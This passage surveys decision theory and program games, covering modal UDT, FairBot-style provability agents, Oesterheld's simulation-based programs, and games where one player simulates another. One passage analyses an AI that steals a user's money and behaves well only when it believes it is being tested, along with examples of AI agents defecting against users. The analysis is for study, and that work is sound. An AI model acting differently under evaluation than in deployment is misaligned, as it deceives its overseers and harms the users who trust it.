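William MacAskill shares Schwarz's main objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). FDT can recommend an action that is worse for the agent, even when the agent knows exactly what each action will lead to, because of how the choice would have turned out in situations that did not occur. MacAskill also argues that there is no precise fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. This is a difficulty for the definition of fairness as well as for FDT, since excluding drnickbone's problems would require a way to tell when a predictor is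 simulating a particular theory. Fairness is easier to define for agents that are explicit programs and decide by searching for proofs, because logic can then express what it means for a payoff to depend only on what the agent does.

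## Fairness defined in provability logic, and what it means for program games

In November 2014, Benja Fallenstein of MIRI wrote forum posts that define fair decision problems for agents that decide by searching for proofs. No proof-based decision theory does best on every fair problem, but for each fair problem some version of updateless decision theory (UDT) does as well as any agent could. UDT, a forerunner of FDT, picks the policy that looks best before any observation. The result about UDT does not extend to most program games, because an opponent such as FairBot responds to what it can prove about an agent, not only to what the agent does.

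### A universe with a slot for an agent

Fallenstein describes a decision situation with two programs. The universe program calculates the outcome, and it runs the agent program whenever it needs the agent's action. In Newcomb's problem, it runs the agent once to determine whether the opaque box is filled and again to determine which boxes the agent takes. The agent can't run the universe program, because the two would then run each other forever. Instead it searches for proofs about the universe program's code, such as a proof that taking one box leads to $1,000,000.

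A decision problem is a universe program with a slot for an agent, and a decision theory is an agent program with a slot for a universe. Putting each into the other's slot should produce an action and an outcome. But the two programs refer to each other, so it isn't obvious that exactly one action is consistent with both.

Vladimir Slepnev (posting as cousin_it), who had also found the proof that two FairBots cooperate, supplied the tool for this in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. He restated UDT in Gödel–Löb provability logic (GL), a small language with "true", "false", connectives such as "and" and "if", and the operator □ for "PA proves". This works because of a theorem explained in *A primer on provability logic*. A definition in GL that refers to itself only inside □ always has a solution, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. So a decision theory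 that refers to the universe only inside □ takes one definite action on each problem. Fallenstein calls such theories modal, after the logicians' term for operators like □.

A computer can also work out whether GL proves a given formula. This lets people calculate what an agent that searches through infinitely many proofs would do, even though nobody could run it. Two of the researchers behind FairBot and PrudentBot wrote a program that did this for matches between such agents.

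### Same action, same outcome

Fallenstein calls a problem extensional if any two agents that take the same action in it get the same outcome. If *a* and *b* are the actions of two agents, and P(*a*) and P(*b*) are the outcomes they get, the condition is (*a* ↔ *b*) → (P(*a*) ↔ P(*b*)). The problem is provably extensional if GL proves this. Such a problem amounts to a table with one outcome for each action, regardless of who takes it or why.

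A universe that uses the agent's program only by running it always meets the condition. Newcomb's problem meets it, since anyone who takes one box gets $1,000,000 and anyone who takes both gets $1,000. Defenders of CDT need not accept this definition of fairness, because it treats the prediction and the choice as two runs of one program. The contents of the box then vary with the action, whereas defenders of CDT hold them fixed. The definition also counts the first of drnickbone's problems for TDT as fair, because the simulated TDT agent is a fixed part of that universe, and the universe uses the real agent's program only by running it.

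A universe that relies on proofs about the agent can fail the condition. Suppose it pays $100 to every agent that PA proves will press a button. One agent always presses the button, and another presses it if and only if PA is consistent. PA is consistent, so both press. PA proves that the first agent presses, but it can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the second one does. The first agent gets $100 and the second gets nothing for the same action.

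### An "evil" problem for every theory

Fallenstein then turned drnickbone's argument into a theorem. Take any modal decision theory, T, and give it a red button and a green button.

1. Write a universe program that compares two button presses. It pays $1 if they are the same and $100 if they differ.
2. Let T face this universe with its own action in both places, and calculate what it does. Because T refers to the universe only inside □, there is exactly one answer. Suppose T presses red.
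3. Keep T's action as the second press, and leave the first place open as the slot for an agent.

The result is T's "evil" problem. When T fills the slot, the universe again compares T's action with T's action, so T presses red as before and gets $1. An agent that always presses green gets $100. If T had pressed green in the second step, an agent that always presses red would get the $100 instead.

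The universe runs the agent in the slot and does nothing else with it, so the problem is provably extensional. Any agent that chooses red gets $1, and any agent that chooses green gets $100. T could have been any modal decision theory, so no such theory does best on every fair problem.

The table is simple, but T has to extract it from the universe's code, which contains T. If T proved that green pays $100 and pressed green for that reason, the second press would be green too, so green would pay $1 and the proof would have been wrong.

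### How modal UDT chooses

Slepnev's modal version of UDT is a short algorithm:

```
FOR each outcome, from best to worst:
    FOR each action, in a fixed order:
        IF PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome"
        THEN take this action and stop;
Take the first action on the list.
```

The agent makes no observations in these problems, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an action. Running the algorithm would require a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether a search with no time limit will ever succeed.

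In Newcomb's problem, modal UDT starts with the best outcome, $1,001,000. No agent gets this amount if the universe predicts by running the agent, and PA can prove this. So if PA proved "if I take one box, I get $1,001,000", it would also prove that the agent does not take one box. But the agent would take one box as soon as it found the first proof, so PA would have proved something false. The same goes for taking both boxes, so modal UDT moves on to the next outcome, $1,000,000. PA proves that taking one box leads to this outcome, so modal UDT takes one box.

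The agent in *Embedded Agency* that chose $5 over $10 went wrong because it found a proof about an action it then didn't take. Modal UDT acts on a proof about the action it takes, so if PA is sound, it gets the outcome it proved. In the same problem, it would first look for a proof that taking the $5 yields $10. If PA is sound, there is no such proof, because the agent would act on it and get only $5. It would then take the $10.

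Modal UDT can't get more than $1 on its own evil problem, however. PA proves that the agent gets $1 whichever button it presses, because the universe compares modal UDT's action with that same action. The agent finds no proof that either button pays $100, so it presses the first button on its list.

### Enough axioms for any one fair problem

The positive theorem is that for every provably extensional problem, there is a true statement φ such that modal UDT, when it searches for proofs in PA with φ added as an axiom, gets the best outcome any agent could get.

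In the proof, φ is the problem's own table. For the evil problem, φ is "red pays $1 and green pays $100". With this axiom the agent can prove that pressing green yields $100, so its search ends there at the latest. It can't end earlier with a worse action, because that would require a proof that some action yields more than $100, or that a button earlier in the list also yields $100. Since PA and φ are both true, the agent would then actually get that outcome, which the table rules out.

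The theorem does not conflict with the evil problem, because the universe in that problem simulates modal UDT with PA alone, and modal UDT with φ is a different agent. The stronger agent has its own evil problem, for which it would need a further axiom. In the theorem, the choice of axioms depends on the problem, and no single set suits every problem.

Giving the agent the table of payoffs seems close to giving it the answer. Paul Christiano suggested a stronger version of the result, which *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves in detail. In this version, modal UDT does at least as well as any rival modal theory on a provably extensional problem if modal UDT's proof system can prove what the rival does and what the rival gets. For example, if the rival presses green and gets $100, extensionality means that anyone who presses green gets $100. Modal UDT can prove this about itself,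 so it presses green unless it has already found something as good or better.

On this view, the agent that wins an evil problem has more information than the loser, not better judgement. Christiano compared this to an agent with 11 years to think beating one with 10.

A comment on the same post reports a simplification by Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff that removes the need for special axioms. It uses the series PA+1, PA+2 and so on, in which each system adds the axiom that the previous one is consistent. For every GL statement without variables, PA+*n* settles the statement once *n* is large enough, and the entries in a problem's table are all such statements. Modal UDT therefore does as well as possible on any given fair problem if *n* is high enough for that problem. These axioms don't mention buttons or money, which largely answers the complaint that the agent is being told the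 answer. Somebody still has to pick *n*, and no single *n* is high enough for every fair problem.

In this theorem, an agent does "as well as possible" if no other agent would have done better in its place, which is how a designer would judge it. Fallenstein, Nate Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran proved the first version, for proofs of limited length. *Third-person counterfactuals* recounts that they could also have asked whether the same agent would have done better by acting differently. They chose the designer's test because it seemed easier, although the post says that the other question "seems to be what we really care about".

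The two questions have different answers in the evil problem. A designer who replaces T with an agent that presses green gains $99. From the agent's standpoint, T made no mistake, because if T had pressed green, the simulated T would have done so too, and T would still have got $1.

### When the universe predicts by proof

The theorem assumes that the outcome depends on what the agent does. Patrick LaVictoire, working with Herreshoff, showed how quickly it fails when the outcome depends on what PA can prove about the agent. He described two universes, each with a left button and a right button:

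- The first pays if PA proves that the agent presses left.
- The second pays if PA proves that the agent presses right.

No modal decision theory can win in both universes, though winning in either one is easy. An agent that always presses left wins in the first, and one that always presses right wins in the second. A person told which universe they were in would press the winning button.

If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, so every proof search would succeed in both universes. A modal theory's choice depends only on which statements have proofs, so it would press the same button in both. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if PA is inconsistent, the theory presses the same button in both universes.

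Now suppose the theory wins both. PA must then prove that the theory presses left in the first and right in the second, and hence that it presses different buttons. Combining the two results, PA proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't do that unless it is inconsistent, so the theory loses at least one of the two.

The result depends on the theory being modal. A cruder program could compare the universe's text with a stored copy of each universe, as the matching program does with its opponent's text, and press the appropriate button. PA could easily prove what that program does.

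The result also depends on how strong the predictor's logic is. If the universes use PA+100 instead of PA, the argument fails, because PA+100 proves that PA is consistent. A comment on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* points out that one agent can then win in both universes by pressing one button if its proof search succeeds and the other if it fails. The commenter expects that with *N* buttons and one such universe for each, the predictor needs at least PA+(*N* − 1).

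The post also shows that a stronger predictor doesn't solve the problem in general. Its example is a version of modal UDT that moves to a stronger proof system after every failed search. In one universe, the first action pays 5, and the second pays 10 or 0 depending on what a still stronger system proves about the agent. The agent can't prove that that system is consistent, so it can't prove that the second action pays 10. It therefore takes the first action and gets 5, while an agent that always takes the second action gets 10.

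Fallenstein found a similar failure that is more troubling from the agent's standpoint. Pressing green pays $5. Pressing red pays $10, unless PA proves that the agent won't press red, in which case it pays nothing. An agent that always presses red gets $10, but modal UDT using PA presses green and gets $5.

It does so because PA proves "if I press red, I get nothing". Suppose this statement had a proof. PA also proves that green pays $5, so modal UDT would press red only if it had first found a proof that red pays $10 or $5. The two proofs would give red different payoffs, so together they would prove that the agent doesn't press red. Red would then pay nothing. The statement thus follows from its own provability, so PA proves it by Löb's theorem.

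PA never proves that the agent won't press red, and red would have paid $10. The agent has a valid proof about what each button leads to and picks the one with the better proven outcome, but the choice is still intuitively wrong. Failure on the evil problem is excusable because the universe punishes the agent for being the agent it is, but nothing in this universe does that.

### Why most program games are not fair problems

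A player in a program game can treat the opponent's program as part of the universe. If the opponent is DefectBot, the problem is extensional, because DefectBot defects against every program. LaVictoire noted that the optimality theorem covers only games like this, with one real player. If the opponent also reasons about the agent, modal UDT still takes a definite action, but the proof that it does well no longer works.

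Two programs can take the same action against FairBot and receive different payoffs. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which gets 3. A program that cooperates if PA is consistent also cooperates, but PA can't prove that it will, so FairBot defects and the program gets 0.

FairBot meets a weaker condition, which Barasz and colleagues call being behavioural. Two programs are behaviourally equivalent if, for every opponent, PA proves that they act alike. A behavioural program treats any two equivalent opponents alike. Barasz and colleagues prove that every modal program is behavioural. The matching program is not, because adding a comment to its opponent's code is enough to make it defect. Therefore, no modal program does what the matching program does.

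The table shows which differences between two programs can affect how an opponent treats them.

| Opponent | Different code, but PA proves they always act alike | Always act alike, but PA can't prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching program | Can matter | Can matter |
| FairBot, PrudentBot | Never matters | Can matter |
| CooperateBot, DefectBot | Never matters | Never matters |

PrudentBot departs from extensionality in another way, by checking how its opponent acts towards DefectBot. It is therefore an unfair opponent by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, which excludes payoffs that depend on what an agent would do in some other problem.

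Excluding such opponents would leave little to study, because programs in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate safely by responding to something about each other before either has acted. Modal programs respond to proofs about each other.

### TrollBot, JustBot and WaitFairBot

No program is the best one to submit against every opponent that reads code, because for any program X, someone can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. Barasz and colleagues compare this with results published in the early 1990s by the economists Luca Anderlini and David Canning on games between programs that can read each other's code.

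Restricting the contest to modal programs excludes opponents that single out X by its text, but three obstacles remain.

TrollBot cooperates with a program if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot, so it rewards behavior that looks foolish. CooperateBot gets 3 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot each get 1. More generally, if two modal programs act differently against even one modal opponent, then some modal program cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Any choice that helps a program in one match can therefore be punished by a third program in another.

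JustBot cooperates with a program if PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot. FairBot uses the same test, so the two always take the same action against a given opponent. But JustBot's test doesn't check how the opponent acts towards JustBot itself. A program that recognises FairBot's text, cooperates with it and defects against everything else gets 4 against JustBot, which gets 0. That program isn't modal, and no modal program can exploit JustBot. A standard based only on modal opponents would therefore rate JustBot as highly as FairBot, even though only FairBot is safe from exploitation.

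WaitFairBot has a version for each number *K*, and that version cooperates if PA+*K* is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. PA+*K* is consistent, but an opponent has to prove this before it can predict that WaitFairBot will cooperate. The original FairBot uses only PA, which can't prove that PA is consistent, let alone PA+*K*, so the two defect against each other.

A FairBot that used PA+(*K* + 1) would reach mutual cooperation with this WaitFairBot but not with the next version. Barasz and colleagues state that every modal program that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once *K* is large enough, but they omit the proof because of its length. As with modal UDT, no single level of axioms is enough for every opponent, although each opponent can be handled at some level.

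### Equilibrium, or doing well against reasonable opponents

In a program equilibrium, each program is a best reply to the one the other player submits, so it doesn't have to be the best against every possible opponent. FairBot and PrudentBot form such an equilibrium despite the existence of TrollBot, because neither player can get more than 3 by switching programs. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* notes that this pair also meets the stricter standard of strong Nash equilibrium, which means that the players could not both do better even if they changed programs together. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no strong Nash equilibrium.

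Equilibrium is also a problem in games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match while the second wins if they differ. In the ordinary game, each player can toss a coin and win half the time. Suppose instead that the players submit modal programs, which are deterministic. For any finite list of such programs, another modal program beats them all, in effect by reasoning through one more level of consistency than any program on the list.

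There is still no equilibrium if players choose their programs at random. Whatever probabilities a player assigns, some finite list of programs accounts for at least 99% of the total, and the opponent can submit a program that beats every program on that list. Each player can therefore always win at least 99% of the time by changing programs. In an equilibrium, both players would already have to be winning that often, which is impossible. The post restores equilibrium by letting the programs themselves randomise, so that each player can submit a program that ignores its opponent and tosses a coin.

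Cooperation can be harder still in larger groups. Three pirates each propose a division of ten gold coins, and a proposal takes effect if two of them make it. If no two agree, the coins go overboard. Whatever division they reach, two pirates could do better by splitting the third one's share, and reading each other's code doesn't change this. The post leaves open whether modal programs are a good model of coordination in general or a "one-act pony" suited to the Prisoner's Dilemma. One commenter thought this line of work was already giving way to decision theory based on logical inductors, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

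Barasz and colleagues instead wanted a program that could do well against unfamiliar opponents. Being part of an equilibrium doesn't show how well a program does against opponents outside it. They call PrudentBot "good enough" among the modal programs one might expect to encounter. Some of these, like CooperateBot and DefectBot, act without predicting their opponent, and others, like FairBot, cooperate only on the basis of a prediction. They argue that TrollBot and JustBot would not arise naturally.

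That seems a sensible guess about which programs people would write, but PrudentBot's high score depends on it, because the guess leaves out opponents that would lower the score. A researcher who expected to meet many TrollBots would submit CooperateBot instead. Barasz and colleagues asked whether anyone could make their reasoning formal, and put a natural definition of optimality among modal programs first on their list of open problems.

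## Programs that simulate each other

A program can find out what its opponent will do by running the opponent's code, without proving anything about it. It can then cooperate if the opponent cooperates and defect if the opponent defects. This rule works if only one player uses it, but if both do, the programs run each other forever. FairBot avoids this regress through Löb's theorem, though it is enough to flip a biased coin to decide whether to simulate the opponent.

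### A small chance of cooperating without looking

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that he calls εGroundedFairBot, where ε (epsilon) is a small probability such as 1%:

```
WITH probability ε: cooperate and stop;
OTHERWISE run the opponent against this program and copy its action.
```

When two of these programs meet, Alice's will probably run Bob's, which will probably run Alice's again, and so on. But each call has a 1% chance of ending the chain. The chance that the chain is still going is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, after 100 calls and about 0.004% after 1,000. The programs therefore halt with probability 1, after an average of 1/ε calls, which is 100 here. The last call in the chain cooperates and all the earlier ones copy it, so both programs are certain to cooperate.

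Suppose that Bob submits some other program, which cooperates with Alice's with probability *q*. Alice's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*, because it either cooperates at once or copies what it sees. Bob gets 3 whenever Alice's program cooperates and another 1 whenever his own defects, so his expected payoff is

3(ε + (1 − ε)*q*) + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*q*.

If ε is below 2/3, this rises with *q*, and Bob does best by always cooperating, which earns him 3. Two εGroundedFairBots are therefore in program equilibrium. They can be written in different code and have different values of ε. One of them can use the naive rule, without a coin, as long as the other uses a coin.

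Unlike FairBot, the program is slightly exploitable. With ε at 1%, it gets 0.99 against DefectBot, which gets 1.03. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round, where it loses a little to a constant defector, and then copies the opponent's previous move. He shows how to turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs in the same way, and the programs are exactly as exploitable as the strategies. But the method covers only strategies that respond to the opponent's last move, so it can't reproduce "grim trigger", which defects forever after a single defection.

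Cooper and colleagues point out that simulation has a practical advantage over proof because it also works with large neural networks that may be too complex for proofs. But a small ε means a long chain of calls that accomplish nothing. When Filan raised this in their interview, Oesterheld suggested that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and choose the length of the chain at random, without making the calls.

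They also discussed how εGroundedFairBot cooperates with CooperateBot even though it could safely defect. Oesterheld was unsure how bad this is. A designer who knows the theory might choose a program at random from a list that starts with CooperateBot. The second program on the list cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with the second, and so on. A program that defects against CooperateBot then loses the second program's cooperation. In an ordinary tournament, though, Oesterheld would expect a CooperateBot to be a mistake and would try to exploit it.

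### Simulation meets proof

Two designers who both want robust cooperation might choose different methods. In his note on compatibility, Oesterheld showed that their programs can still cooperate.

Suppose that Alice submits FairBot and Bob submits εGroundedFairBot. Bob's program either cooperates at once or copies Alice's, so it cooperates if hers does. Alice's program cooperates if PA proves that Bob's does. A proof that Bob's program cooperates would therefore make Bob's program cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, so both programs cooperate. If Alice instead submits CIMCIC, which looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates", the proof doesn't require Löb's theorem, because the statement follows directly from the definition of Bob's program.

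PrudentBot needs a small change because it requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and εGroundedFairBot occasionally cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld's modified PrudentBot accepts a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with at least a certain probability, such as 95%. If ε is 1%, εGroundedFairBot passes this test and the two cooperate. With this change, any two of the four programs cooperate and are in equilibrium. The matching program still defects against all of them.

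### Three or more players

With three players, each program has two opponents to simulate, and each simulation may start two more, so the number of simulations nearly doubles at every level. Let *h* be the probability that a call ever finishes. A call either stops at once, with probability ε, or needs both of its simulations to finish, so *h* = ε + (1 − ε)*h*². If ε is below one half, *h* is the smaller solution, ε/(1 − ε). With ε at 1%, a call would finish only about 1% of the time.

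Simulating one randomly chosen opponent avoids the problem, and in some games this is enough to sustain cooperation. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player either gives 1 to everyone or keeps 2. If every program copies a randomly chosen opponent, cooperation is an equilibrium for ε up to 1/3. This works because defecting punishes everyone, so the programs don't need to identify who defected first.

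In another of their games, player 1 can punish only by taking 3 from player 2 or player 3 and giving it to the other. If she simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 may have defected unprovoked or may be punishing player 3. She can't tell which of them to punish without simulating both.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by making all the simulations stop together. Every program receives the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and the position of the first number below ε determines how far back each program looks. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. The third number is the first below 0.1, so each program acts as if it were in round 3 of a repeated game. To find out what happened in round 2, it runs all the programs with the first number removed. For round 1, it removes the first two. A program whose list begins with 0.04 acts without simulating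 anyone, so the process stops.

The simulated programs can't detect that further rounds follow theirs. Many of the simulations are duplicates, and if the programs didn't store and reuse the results, their average running time would be infinite for small ε, even though they would be certain to halt.

With this method, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for any number of players. Simulating programs can reach any payoffs that are possible with a shared random signal, as long as every player gets more than their minimax payoff, the lowest payoff that the others can force on them. Two earlier proposals used a shared device in a similar way. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) did so for players who can disclose private information, and Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) let players simulate their whole interaction together.

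The theorem requires some of the prior agreement that simulation was supposed to make unnecessary. If the designers choose different values of ε, their programs still halt but no longer behave as if playing one repeated game. The designers must also agree on a public source of random numbers. Programs that use private random numbers are likely to be punished, and Oesterheld acknowledged to Filan that this might be too strict in some games.

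### What private randomness rules out

Without a shared list of random numbers, each program has to use its own in its simulations, so different programs can see different histories. Cooper and colleagues show why this matters with an example of three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects takes 14, but only the first two defectors in numerical order succeed, and everyone else gets nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If two do so, the lawyer enforces a fair split and all three get 9, but if only one does, the lawyer can't stop a defector.

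Suppose the first pirate submits a program that defects with probability 3/4. The program can base this choice on a random number that stays the same throughout an opponent's simulations, so running more simulations doesn't help the opponent. Each of the other two pirates notices the defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other and of what the first pirate actually does.

If the other two pirates respond by hiring lawyers, both do so at most 9/16 of the time. The first pirate gets 9 when both do and averages 13 otherwise, for an overall average of 10.75. If they respond by defecting, the first pirate still averages about 10.66. Either way, defecting beats cooperating, which gives 10. With a shared list, the other two would notice the same defections and hire lawyers together.

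Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, programs that rely only on simulation cannot sustain full cooperation among these pirates. Matching programs can, because they detect any change to a program's text with certainty. Simulation tolerates differences in code, but without shared randomness it cannot reach some equilibria that matching can. This limitation disappears in games where each player's action contributes separately to everyone's payoff, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For those games, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem without shared randomness. In other games, the exact set of outcomes that simulation can reach is still unknown.

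### The agent that may be a simulation

So far, the designers have chosen the programs. Conitzer and Oesterheld also consider what a program should do if it can reason about its own situation and knows that its opponent may be simulating it.

In a standard trust game, player 1 can give player 2 $10, which triples to $30. Player 2 can then return any amount, such as $15, which would leave both better off than if player 1 had kept the money. But once player 2 has the $30, it has no selfish reason to return anything. Player 1 can foresee this, so it gives nothing.

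Suppose that both players are AI agents and that player 1 can simulate player 2. Player 2 finds itself holding $30. It might be a simulation that player 1 is running to see whether player 2 would pay anything back. In that case, returning money leads player 1 to give the real player 2 $30. If player 2 is in the real game, it simply loses the money it returns. Player 2's choice depends on how likely it is to be the simulation.

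Philosophers study this kind of question through the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which someone is woken once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and can't remember any earlier awakening. Conitzer and Oesterheld give a version in which a car's AI wakes up to take control when the driver is in serious trouble, and keeps no record of having done so. Half of all drivers are good and will cause one such emergency, while the other half are bad and will cause two. When the AI wakes up, how likely is it that its driver is good?

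"Thirders" answer 1/3, because 100 good and 100 bad drivers lead to 300 awakenings, only 100 of which involve a good driver. "Halfers" answer 1/2, reasoning that the AI was certain to wake up at least once with either kind of driver, so it learns nothing new by waking up. Philosophers have not settled the matter.

According to Conitzer and Oesterheld, which answer leads to better decisions depends on the agent's decision theory, so comparing decisions does not settle the question by itself. To a first approximation, thirders decide well with CDT and halfers with EDT.

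In the trust game, for example, suppose that player 1 simulates player 2 once with probability 3/4, and otherwise gives it the $10 without checking. After a simulation, player 1 gives the $10 only if the simulated player 2 returned $12. Player 2 is then certain to keep $18 if it always returns $12, but averages only $7.50 if it never returns anything, because it gets $30 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. Always returning $12 is player 2's best policy, even if it can randomise.

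If player 2 follows CDT and expects to pay on any other occasion when it faces this choice, it weighs the $18 it would secure by paying if it is the simulation against the $12 it would lose by paying if it is not.

| | Chance of being the simulation | Expected gain from paying | Expected cost of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder with CDT | 3/7 | $7.71 | $6.86 |
| Halfer with CDT | 3/8 | $6.75 | $7.50 |

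The thirder gives equal weight to awakenings that are equally likely to happen. The halfer keeps the original 3/4 probability that player 1 runs a simulation, and divides it equally between the simulated and the real player 2. The thirder pays, but the halfer has an incentive to keep the money, so it can't settle on the best policy. A halfer who uses EDT does pay, because its choice is also evidence of what it does on the other occasion, so it compares $18 for paying with $7.50 for not paying.

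Thirders give extra weight to the case in which they decide twice. Agents who use EDT instead count both decisions in that case. A halfer who uses CDT does neither, and so fails to take the second decision into account.

### When simulating costs money

The example took the chance of a simulation as given, but player 1 has to decide whether to run one. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied that decision in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), for games where only one player can simulate the other and doing so reduces that player's payoff. They assume that the simulated AI can't tell that it is in a simulation, or can't react if it can tell.

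Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage them. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble each make $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Without simulation, Alice expects the AI to defect and walks away. Bobble then shares some of the AI's code, so Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate it.

Alice can't simulate every time in equilibrium. If she did, Bobble would always cooperate, and she would do better to save the $7,000. But if she never simulated, Bobble would defect. In the cooperative equilibrium, Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts blindly, and Bobble defects with probability 7%.

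Neither side can then gain by changing its strategy. Bobble gets $25,000 from cooperating, and the same on average from defecting, which has a 1/6 chance of yielding $150,000. Alice gets $16,250 on average whether she simulates or not. Both are better off than if she had walked away, but there is still an equilibrium in which she does.

If the simulation cost $1,000 instead, Alice would still run it 5/6 of the time, because that rate leaves Bobble indifferent. Bobble's defection rate would fall to 1%.

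Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation lets both players gain in a broad class of games where lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle. In other games, simulation can hurt both players, for example when the simulated player will cooperate only if it can keep its intentions private.

These results assume that the simulation reveals the exact action the AI will take. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers an AI that can use random numbers the simulator can't predict, so simulation reveals only the probability of each action. In the paper's version of the trust game, Alice gains $20,000 if Bob's robot cooperates and loses $100,000 if it defects. She will trust the robot if it cooperates more than 100/120 (about 83%) of the time.

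Bob therefore has no reason to submit a robot that cooperates more often than that. If Alice paid to simulate his robot, she would still trust it, but her expected profit would be too small to cover the cost of the simulation. So in the only equilibrium, she walks away without simulating.

Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can also choose partial trust, with smaller gains and losses. If the robot cooperated less than about 88% of the time, she would switch from full to partial trust, which would cost Bob money. He therefore mostly submits a robot that cooperates about 88% of the time, and occasionally one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates the robot and sometimes gives partial trust without simulating it. If simulation is cheap enough, both Alice and Bob make a profit.

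Randomising also helps an agent that knows it will face a test. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) describes an AI that can invest a user's money, which is worth 1 to the AI, or steal it, which is worth 3. The user first runs the AI once in simulation and doesn't deploy it if it steals there. The AI can't tell the simulation from reality, so it must use the same probability *p* of investing in both. It passes the test with probability *p* and then receives *p* + 3(1 − *p*) on average, for an expected payoff of 3*p* − 2*p*². This is highest, at 9/8, when *p* is 3/4, so an AI that passes the test still steals a quarter of the time.

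If the AI could recognise the simulation, it would invest there and steal in reality, for a payoff of 3. A user who can't prevent the AI from randomising can run the test twice. The expected payoff is then 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is highest when the AI always invests. Cooper and colleagues use the same method in a trust game where a single simulation isn't enough to keep the other player honest.

In these problems, the agent faces the same choice more than once without remembering the earlier occasions, which game theorists call imperfect recall. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) includes simulation problems among its benchmarks for algorithms. It distinguishes CDT and EDT equilibria. Both treat the agent's choices at different moments as if different selves made them.

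## Agents that know only how similar they are

Programs that inspect or simulate each other need access to each other's code. Many agents will know far less, perhaps only that the same company trained both of them, or that they tend to reach the same conclusions. Hofstadter's idea of superrationality suggests that even this could be a reason to cooperate. More recent models give conditions under which this kind of similarity is enough for cooperation.

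### Hofstadter's letter game

The chapter on rational agency in Clifton's agenda illustrates superrationality with a game that Oesterheld adapted from one Hofstadter described in 1983. Twenty people receive the same letter and must each reply C or D without contacting one another. Replying C adds $2 to every other participant's payment, and replying D adds $5 to one's own. The participants care only about their own money. At the end of the letter, they read that Hofstadter chose them all for their rationality and their good decisions in strange situations.

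If everyone replies C, each participant gets 19 × $2 = $38. If everyone replies D, each gets $5. CDT recommends D, because it adds $5 whatever the others reply. A superrational participant reasons that equally rational people facing the same problem will all arrive at the same answer. The only possible results are then $38 each or $5 each, so the participant chooses C.

EDT can favour C even if a participant doesn't expect everyone to give the same reply. Suppose she thinks that each of the others will reply C with probability *a* if she replies C, and with probability *b* if she replies D. She then expects $38 × *a* from C and $38 × *b* + $5 from D, so C is better if *a* exceeds *b* by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 4 and 0, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so cooperating is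 better if *a* exceeds *b* by more than 1/3.

The gap that EDT requires shrinks as the number of participants grows. Clifton considers the extreme case of an infinite universe, which might contain infinitely many agents, some of which could in principle cooperate across regions that can never make contact. Oesterheld introduced this idea as "multiverse-wide superrationality", and Clifton calls it evidential cooperation in large worlds. He also cites the "evidentialist wager", the argument that people unsure whether CDT or EDT is right should lean towards EDT, because their choices matter far more if EDT is right. But he thinks this kind of cooperation needs much more study. An agent might have to simulate distant agents to learn about them, which may not be feasible, and reasoning about them could expose it to new dangers.

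All of this depends on what links one agent's decision to another's, and Clifton suggests three possibilities. Two agents may tend to make the same decisions across some range of problems. An agent's action may be evidence about how many agents act that way in similar situations. Or one program's decision may be evidence about another's because their source code is similar. For this last case, Clifton would like a rigorous account of what makes source code similar. A commenter on the chapter added that an agent's reasons for cooperating also matter, because other agents are more likely to share some reasons than others.

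### Policies that receive a measure of difference

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and three colleagues replace the informal idea of reasoning alike with a measurement. As in a program game, each player submits a policy to act for them. Before acting, each policy receives a single number indicating how different the two policies are. A mediator might supply this number, or the agents might be able to see that their policies came from the same code base.

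In the simplest case, a policy is a threshold. It cooperates if the number it receives is at most the threshold, and defects otherwise. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus noise, a random amount between 0 and 1 that is independent for each policy. If Alice submits 0.5 and Bob submits 0.75, the gap is 0.25. Alice's policy cooperates if its noise is at most 0.25, which happens a quarter of the time. Bob's cooperates if its noise is at most 0.5, which happens half the time.

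If both submit a threshold of 1, both policies always cooperate and each player gets 3. The table shows what happens if Bob keeps his threshold at 1 and Alice lowers hers.

| Alice's threshold | Alice's policy cooperates | Bob's policy cooperates | Alice's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
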